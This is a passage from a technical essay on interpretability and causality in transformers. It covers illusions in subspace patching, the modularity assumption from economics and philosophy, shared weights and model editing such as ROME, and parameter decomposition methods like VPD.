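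It is therefore more useful to allow unnatural states and check which pathways they activate than to ban them.

### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

Choosing a subspace makes hidden pathways harder to notice. A neuron or a head has a boundary fixed by the architecture, but a researcher can draw a direction anywhere in an activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can change the output as intended even if the component plays no part in the behaviour. The effect comes from combining two directions:

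- A causally disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value on both prompts.

Take a component with two neurons, h1 and h2, where later layers read only h2. Its activation is (1, 0) if "Mary" comes first in the sentence and (−1, 0) if "John" does. Then h1 is disconnected and h2 is dormant. Now patch the direction halfway between them, v = (0.71, 0.71), from the "John" run into the "Mary" run:

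1. The coordinate along v is 0.71 in the "Mary" run and −0.71 in the "John" run.
2. Copying the second value over the first moves the activation by −1.41 along v, which is a change of (−1, −1).
3. The patched activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The difference in h1 has leaked into h2, which later layers do read.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | What later layers read |
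|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| h2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching one direction within the component has an effect, even though patching the whole component does not. The parasite features described in the previous section combine two directions in the same way.

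Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They ran one search over the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which isn't part of the original circuit, and another over the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space to zero.

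The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100% the difference would be zero, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
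| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that can't influence the output by itself, whereas the residual stream direction's effect hardly depends on the corresponding component. The test prompts used new names and a new template, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result.

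In a further test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones when calculating the effect of the patch, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since such a direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one isn't evidence of what the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the stream itself, since everything earlier components write at that position passes through it, and confirming the result with other experiments.

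The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. For example, they can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by slightly changing the output matrix of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, such edits closely resemble an intervention on one direction. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated almost all of the effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

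### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such directions an ordinary part of how networks distribute information over neurons, and they make three main objections.

One objection from Wu and colleagues is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x through the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output y := 2·h2 + h3. The signal is clearly carried by h3. Patching h3 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. Patching the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1) and also changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues split the h3 direction into a part that doesn't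 affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives only 1.8, so the test seems to reject h3.

This calculation appears to be mistaken. Patching a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. With the rescaled vector, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. The corrected example is too small to show whether the test works, because the toy network's output reads a single direction. Once h3 and the misleading direction are rescaled, the part that the output reads is the same for both, so both pass. The MLP in GPT-2 is different because its output matrix reads 768 dimensions.

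Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large proportion without affecting behaviour. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves a tiny difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit usually spreads a signal over several components, so a component that accounts for nearly half of the logit difference is significant. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to learn to return the second fact's answer.

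The deepest objection is that the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the choice of coordinates. The toy network's calculation can be written as x − x + x, which contains two ways of copying x. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden state, the misleading direction takes over the role of h3. The two-neuron example has the same ambiguity. We can describe the component as ignoring the order of the names, or as containing two directions that carry the order and always cancel, as the −1 and 1 in the last two rows of the table suggest.

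Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network can't settle this. They argue that in a real model, the rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, even though MLPs and attention heads seem to do different jobs. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that cancel perfectly. The random weights support their argument, since a cancellation in untrained weights can't have been learned.

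The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search for the order of the names, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 4% in its MLP. Both groups therefore locate the information in the same place. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset.

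Patching a direction shows that changing it can control the output. To claim that the component carries the information in normal use, a researcher should also patch the whole component and remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

### Normalisation connects almost everything

A causal graph is informative mainly because of the arrows it omits, and few arrows can be omitted from a transformer's graph with certainty. The architecture rules out some effects, such as those of later layers on earlier ones. But an earlier component almost always has some effect on a later one at the same position, partly because of normalisation.

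Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 4). Normalisation divides the sum, (3, 4), by its root mean square:

- With both components, the divisor is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, and the result is about (0.85, 1.13).
- With the first component set to zero, the divisor is √(16/2) ≈ 2.83, and the result is about (0, 1.41).

The second coordinate rises from 1.13 to 1.41 even though the first component writes nothing to it. A later head that reads only the second coordinate therefore has both components as parents. Attention has a similar effect, because a stronger match with one token lowers a head's weight on all the other tokens.

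These connections are often weak. If 24 components write perpendicular vectors of equal length, removing one raises the normalised contributions of the others by only about 2%. Makelov and colleagues report that the divisors vary little between examples in a trained model, so normalisation can be treated as roughly linear on ordinary prompts. This approximation isn't justified when an intervention removes a large component, as the example with two components shows.

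### What a threshold leaves out

If nearly every edge has some effect, a sparse circuit depends on a cutoff, such as ACDC's threshold τ or the significance level in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. With a larger sample, the paper's significance test would probably have detected more edges in the same network.

Many weak edges can have a large combined effect. For example, a component might have one incoming edge that changes the output by 1 and a hundred that change it by 0.02 each. A threshold of 0.05 keeps only the first edge. If the effects are additive, the hundred discarded edges together change the output by 2, twice as much as the edge that was kept. If they interact, the total can be larger or smaller.

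Whether a threshold removes an edge also depends on where the researcher measures the effect. Let M := 0.01·A and Y := 200·M. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes M by only 0.01, so any threshold above 0.01 on the change in M would remove the arrow from A to M. But the same intervention changes Y by 2. Measuring the effect on the final output avoids this mistake, though it can miss edges whose effects later cancel.

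Another option is to keep the weak edges and give each one a number. *The Tangled Web They Weave* labels each link with the proportion of a neuron's activation that must be removed before another neuron changes reliably. It measures the change relative to the target neuron's usual variation, so a small but important signal such as M isn't penalised for its scale. Readers can then choose their own cutoff. But the method still needs a statistical test to decide which links to include, and a stricter correction for multiple tests sometimes removed edges, which in turn removed many of the larger groups built on them.

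### Graded causal claims

Claims about whole circuits can also be a matter of degree, and Wu and colleagues treat IIA this way. At 100%, the simple causal model is a faithful explanation under the interventions tested. Below 100%, a higher score gives more confidence in using the model as a stand-in for the network. This is more realistic than requiring a perfect match, which is rare in trained networks, but it gives up two advantages of exact causal models.

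Exact models allow conclusions about interventions that nobody has run. By rule 3 of the do-calculus, a component with no path to the output can't affect it at any value, but a weak effect at natural values doesn't guarantee a weak effect at others. An edge with an effect of 0.02 at natural values may have an effect of 0.3 when the activation is multiplied by 15, and perhaps much more if the larger value activates a dormant pathway. A claim about an edge's strength therefore has to state the range of values it covers.

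Exact matches can also be chained. If a causal model matches a network exactly and a simpler model matches the first one exactly, the simpler model matches the network. Errors can accumulate when the matches are approximate. If each match holds on 90% of the same tests, the simplest model is guaranteed to agree with the network on only 80% of them. After five such matches, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than chance for a question with two equally common answers.

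A researcher can check some of this with a faithfulness test, which ablates all the omitted edges at once and so includes their interactions. Repeating the test with larger or different replacement values shows how quickly the approximation breaks down. Reporting the results separately for each kind of prompt shows failures that an average hides.

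## Shared parameters and the assumption of modularity

The interventions described so far overwrite activations and leave the weights alone. To change a model permanently, for example to correct a fact or remove a dangerous skill, people usually edit the weights instead. Many structural equations can use the same weight, so an edit aimed at one equation may change others too. This conflicts with modularity, the assumption that one structural equation can be changed without changing the others.

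### Autonomy in economics and causal inference

Economists relied on this assumption before Pearl did and called it autonomy. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records two versions. Ragnar Frisch called a parameter autonomous if it stayed the same when other things changed, while Tjalling Koopmans called a relation autonomous if one could move it from one model to another.

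Trygve Haavelmo used the assumption of modularity in 1943 to predict the effects of government policy, as Pearl (2014) recounts in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. Haavelmo's model had equations for consumption, private investment and national income. To find out what would happen if the government adjusted its spending to hold income at a fixed level, he changed the income equation and kept the other two. In 1960, Strotz and Wold proposed deleting the equation instead, and this operation later became the do-operator.

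In Pearl's framework, each equation stands for a mechanism that one can disrupt without disrupting any other. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) puts this in terms of probability. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, and an intervention on one variable changes only that variable's factor. According to the paper, the do-calculus requires modularity. The back-door formula, for example, depends on it because the formula assumes that P(y | a, x) describes Y's response to A both before and after the intervention.

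The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on the same idea. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, links the explanatory value of a relationship to its autonomy. He later listed four conditions that a process I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* summarises:

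1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves unchanged every cause of Y that isn't on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo can break the second condition. Taking a pill delivers the drug, but it may also make the patient optimistic, which can help recovery whether or not the drug works.

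### Cartwright's toaster

In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that many causal systems aren't modular. Her example is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster works as designed, but the lever still causes the rack to move.

Cartwright distinguishes two meanings of modularity. In the first, there could be a second system with the same causal laws except for a new law that fixes one effect. In the second, which is her main target, each effect already has a cause of its own that can move it through its whole range. Daniel Hausman defends something close to the second meaning by arguing that the full cause of a toaster rack's movement includes more than the lever. The bolt, for example, helps to move the rack but doesn't help to break the circuit. Cartwright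 replies that the bolt is part of the reason the toaster has its causal laws, rather than a cause operating inside the toaster.

Interventionists answer more generally that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody can carry it out (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) restated their argument in response to Cartwright's criticisms, not all of which they accepted.

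The distinction is useful for neural networks because they can fail one version of modularity and satisfy the other. In the running example, A and B both copy X, and Asiaee notes that a network has no extra randomness inside it, so neither unit has a cause of its own. But a program can replace A := X with A := 0 and leave B := X unchanged, so the second system that Cartwright's first meaning requires exists.

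Changing one step of a computation without changing the others depends on access to the program. Cartwright imagines a device sealed so tightly that nobody can affect one step without affecting all the others, and asks why its steps shouldn't count as causes. A language model is much like this device for a user who can only send it prompts.

### Where networks share weights

Sharing weights is a basic part of how transformers work, and it takes several forms:

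- **Positions.** An attention head or MLP uses the same weights at every token position. On a prompt of 15 tokens, one head has 15 equations, and an edit to its weights changes all of them.
- **Embeddings.** Some models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Changing a token's row to make the model predict it more often also changes what the model receives when that token appears in the prompt.
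- **Layers.** Looped models send the residual stream through the same layers several times. ALBERT, a language model from 2019, uses one set of weights for all its layers.
- **Tasks.** The same weights process code, recipes and news reports. The architecture doesn't require any particular head to be useful for more than one of these, but training often makes it so.

In a looped model, an edit can also compound. Suppose a state of 1 passes twice through a layer that multiplies it by 2, giving 4. Multiplying by 3 on only one of the passes gives 6, an increase of 2. Changing the shared weight to 3 gives 9, an increase of 5, because the second pass multiplies a value that the edit has already changed.

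### One weight in two equations

The simplest case of sharing has one weight at two positions:

- h1 := w·x1
- h2 := w·x2
- y := h1 + h2

Let w = 2, x1 = 1 and x2 = 3.

| Change | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set w to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both do(h1 = 0) and the weight edit set h1 to 0, but only the first is an intervention on h1 in Woodward's sense. Woodward requires an intervention on h1 to affect y only through h1, and the weight edit also affects y through h2.

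Modularity holds by construction for interventions on activations. Overwriting an activation h1 may change the values of later activations but not the equations that compute them, even if h1 shares a weight with another activation h2.

One could argue that weight edits don't threaten modularity either. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that economic models fail when a policy changes the equations used to predict its effects. Pearl answers that such failures can come from asking the wrong question. If an action I changes X and has side effects, the researcher should calculate P(y | do(I)) instead of P(y | do(x)). Here the edit amounts to replacing two equations at once with h1 := 0·x1 and h2 := 0·x2, and the SCM correctly predicts that y will be 0.

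This defends the formalism, but editing the weights still can't change the two equations separately. No value of w gives both h1 = 0 and h2 = 6. A researcher who finds by patching that h1 contributes 2 to the output can't conclude that some weight edit would remove exactly that contribution. Modularity therefore holds for interventions on activations at chosen positions, but not for edits to a shared weight.

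### Adding the weight to the graph

One fix is to treat the weight as a variable, W, with arrows to both h1 and h2. The equations become h1 := W·x1 and h2 := W·x2. The weight edit is then a hard intervention, do(W = 0), as in the SCM of Ravfogel and colleagues.

The new graph also shows that overwriting one activation is like editing the weight for one position only. Changing W from 2 to 0 has a total effect of −8 on y, with −2 through h1 and −6 through h2. Sending the value 0 only along the arrow from W to h1 gives y = 6, the same as do(h1 = 0).

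But the graph no longer separates the mechanisms. Its equations now describe only multiplying the inputs by W and adding the results, which any network with this architecture does, trained or not. Everything training produced is in the value of W. In a transformer, a head's weight matrix would be a single node with arrows to every position, and every task that uses the head would depend on it. Splitting the matrix into individual numbers creates many more nodes, but each one still has arrows to every position.

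The weight is also fixed once the network is trained, so ordinary runs contain no information about its effect. Giving it a probability distribution would require a population of networks, such as models trained from different random starting points. Cartwright raises the same problem for the bolt in her toaster. The bolt is in place with probability 1 among toasters that meet the design. Among all the toasters a factory produces, some bolts may be loose, but other parts may tend to fail in the same toasters.

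### Do tracing results show where to edit?

The best-known attempt to draw conclusions about weights from interventions on activations is the 2022 work by Meng and colleagues on factual recall. Using causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method described earlier, they found that restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the fact's subject had a particularly large effect. They took this as evidence that these MLPs store facts, and used that idea to develop an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

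ROME treats an MLP's output matrix W as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. If k* is the key for the subject and v* is the value that makes the model produce the new fact, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit alters the MLP's equation at every position, and its side effects depend on how similar the other keys are.

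In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of editing that layer, fact by fact, and found that the two were almost unrelated. Successful edits had seemed to support the tracing results, but edits could also succeed in layers where tracing didn't locate the fact. The choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing added little to the predictions even for editing tasks designed to resemble it more closely.

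Suppose y := m1 + m2, where m1 normally writes 4 and m2 writes 0. Tracing correctly attributes the 4 to m1. We can make y equal 0 by editing m1 to write 0 or by editing m2 to write −4. The second edit works just as well on this input, although m2 contributed nothing to the original answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can even work through a direction that is normally dormant.

Causal tracing measures whether a clean activation restores the old answer in a damaged run, while editing tests whether new weights can produce a different answer in an undamaged run. The result of Hase and colleagues therefore doesn't mean that tracing measures its quantity incorrectly.

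More detailed knowledge of a mechanism may still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to retrain so that a model would lose or replace a fact. One approach chose components by their effect on the output, and another chose those that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream, which earlier work had identified by studying the intermediate steps. Retraining the lookup components had fewer side effects, and the changes survived new prompt formats better and were harder to reverse by further training. This suggests that knowing what a component computes can be useful for editing, while knowing only its location is a poor guide.

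### Components that serve several tasks

Finding a circuit for one task doesn't show what else its components do. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and the model has to name the colour of one of them. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

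They also tested whether the shared structure worked the same way in both tasks. On the coloured-object prompts, they intervened to make four middle-layer heads behave more as they do in the indirect object task, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is better evidence of shared function than overlap alone, because two circuits could use the same head for different purposes.

When a network reuses an attention head across tasks, an explanation of that head may apply to several behaviours. Reuse also makes weight edits riskier, because deleting the head to remove one behaviour could damage the other tasks that depend on it, and testing only the first task wouldn't detect the damage.

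Networks don't always reuse weights when they could, so sharing across operations has to be measured, unlike sharing across positions, which comes from the architecture. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) used learned masks to find which weights a network needs for each operation. In one experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, and the masks often showed that it used different weights for the two additions. To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers copied the input and output weights from one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers couldn't distinguish them. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in the hidden layers.

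### Splitting the weights into separate parts

If heads and matrices aren't separately changeable mechanisms, perhaps some other division of the weights would be. The difficulty with shared weights is one reason to look for such a division, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* gives a weaker one. In a small network, tests that swapped a whole circuit's activations between runs singled out one set of nodes but couldn't distinguish between versions of that circuit with different edges. The essay suggests that activation-based methods may have reached a limit. That seems premature, because patching individual edges could probably distinguish some of these versions.

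Suppose the weight in the earlier example is a row of two numbers, W = (2, 2), and the inputs are x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0, 3). The activations are again 2 and 6. We can write W as (2, 0) + (0, 2), where the first part contributes only to h1 and the second only to h2. Deleting the first part leaves W = (0, 2), which gives h1 = 0, h2 = 6 and y = 6. This permanent edit has the same effect as do(h1 = 0), and modularity holds for the two parts on these inputs. We could not divide the original single number w like this, because both positions used it in the same way.

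Parameter decomposition searches for such parts automatically. Braun and colleagues introduced one method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues followed it with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition in the same year. The newest version in this line is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as

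W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The method then works as follows:

1. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of its strength.
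3. It chooses some masks at random and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to keep the output close to the original under these masks, with as little total importance as possible.

A further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter at many positions. In the example, keeping W = (2, 2) whole gives one subcomponent that matters at both positions, while splitting it gives two that matter at one position each. The total importance is 2 in both cases, so total importance alone doesn't favour either option. The further penalty multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is the subcomponent's total importance over all positions. Summed over the two positions, this gives 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 for the whole weight and 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 for the split, so the method favours the split.

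Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of masks is stricter than requiring it only when all the unimportant subcomponents are deleted at once. If two subcomponents contribute 3 and −3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one changes the output, so both must count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a false decomposition that the stricter test rules out. It has a separate set of weights for each training input, chosen to reproduce the right output, and all the other sets are treated as unimportant on that input. Deleting all the other sets together leaves the output correct, even though the decomposition is only a lookup table. Leaving some of them partly switched on would usually make the output wrong.

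The test doesn't remove the ambiguity that redundancy creates. In the "either suffices" network with X = 1, the method could count A's weight as important and B's as unimportant, because Y stays at 1 whatever fraction of B remains. It could equally do the reverse.

### From toy models to language models

The first evidence that the approach can work came from toy networks with known mechanisms. Braun and colleagues recovered the individual mechanisms of a network that stores more features than it has dimensions, as well as mechanisms that span several layers. Later work found induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

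Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the tied embedding matrix. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically span several heads, so the head may not be the natural unit to change. Some subcomponents seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read.

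The subcomponents weren't fully independent of one another. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With random masks it was 2.84, and with only the important subcomponents it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which the original model had already reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. Masks chosen to do damage were much worse. The divergence from the original output probabilities was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still destroy the output.

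Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, since an adversary can add up tiny effects from many unused parts. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes people want to make, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

The test also differs from a permanent edit. VPD's masks can vary between positions, so a subcomponent may be unimportant at one position and essential at another, but deleting it from the weights removes it at every position. The test supports a claim about permanent deletion only where the subcomponent's importance is zero.

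Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They tie each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, which narrows the set of possible decompositions. They also train the decomposition to reproduce the output of the matrix under study, which is easier to scale than reproducing the whole model's output. They report recovering mechanisms behind the indirect object circuit and making causal edits. However, reproducing a matrix's output is a different requirement from still working under every combination of deletions, so the larger scale doesn't show that the parts can be changed more independently.

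Editing is the most direct test of whether the parts can be changed separately. In one example, Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the small model closes the angle bracket after "< u , v", which it does with probability 0.547. Deleting one MLP subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, deleting another lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. Probability shifted to other closing symbols, which suggests that these subcomponents help choose the kind of bracket.

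They also changed what one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The subcomponent responds to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both.

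Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit shows that someone can use a decomposition to make a targeted change to the weights. It doesn't yet show an advantage over ordinary training when enough examples are available.
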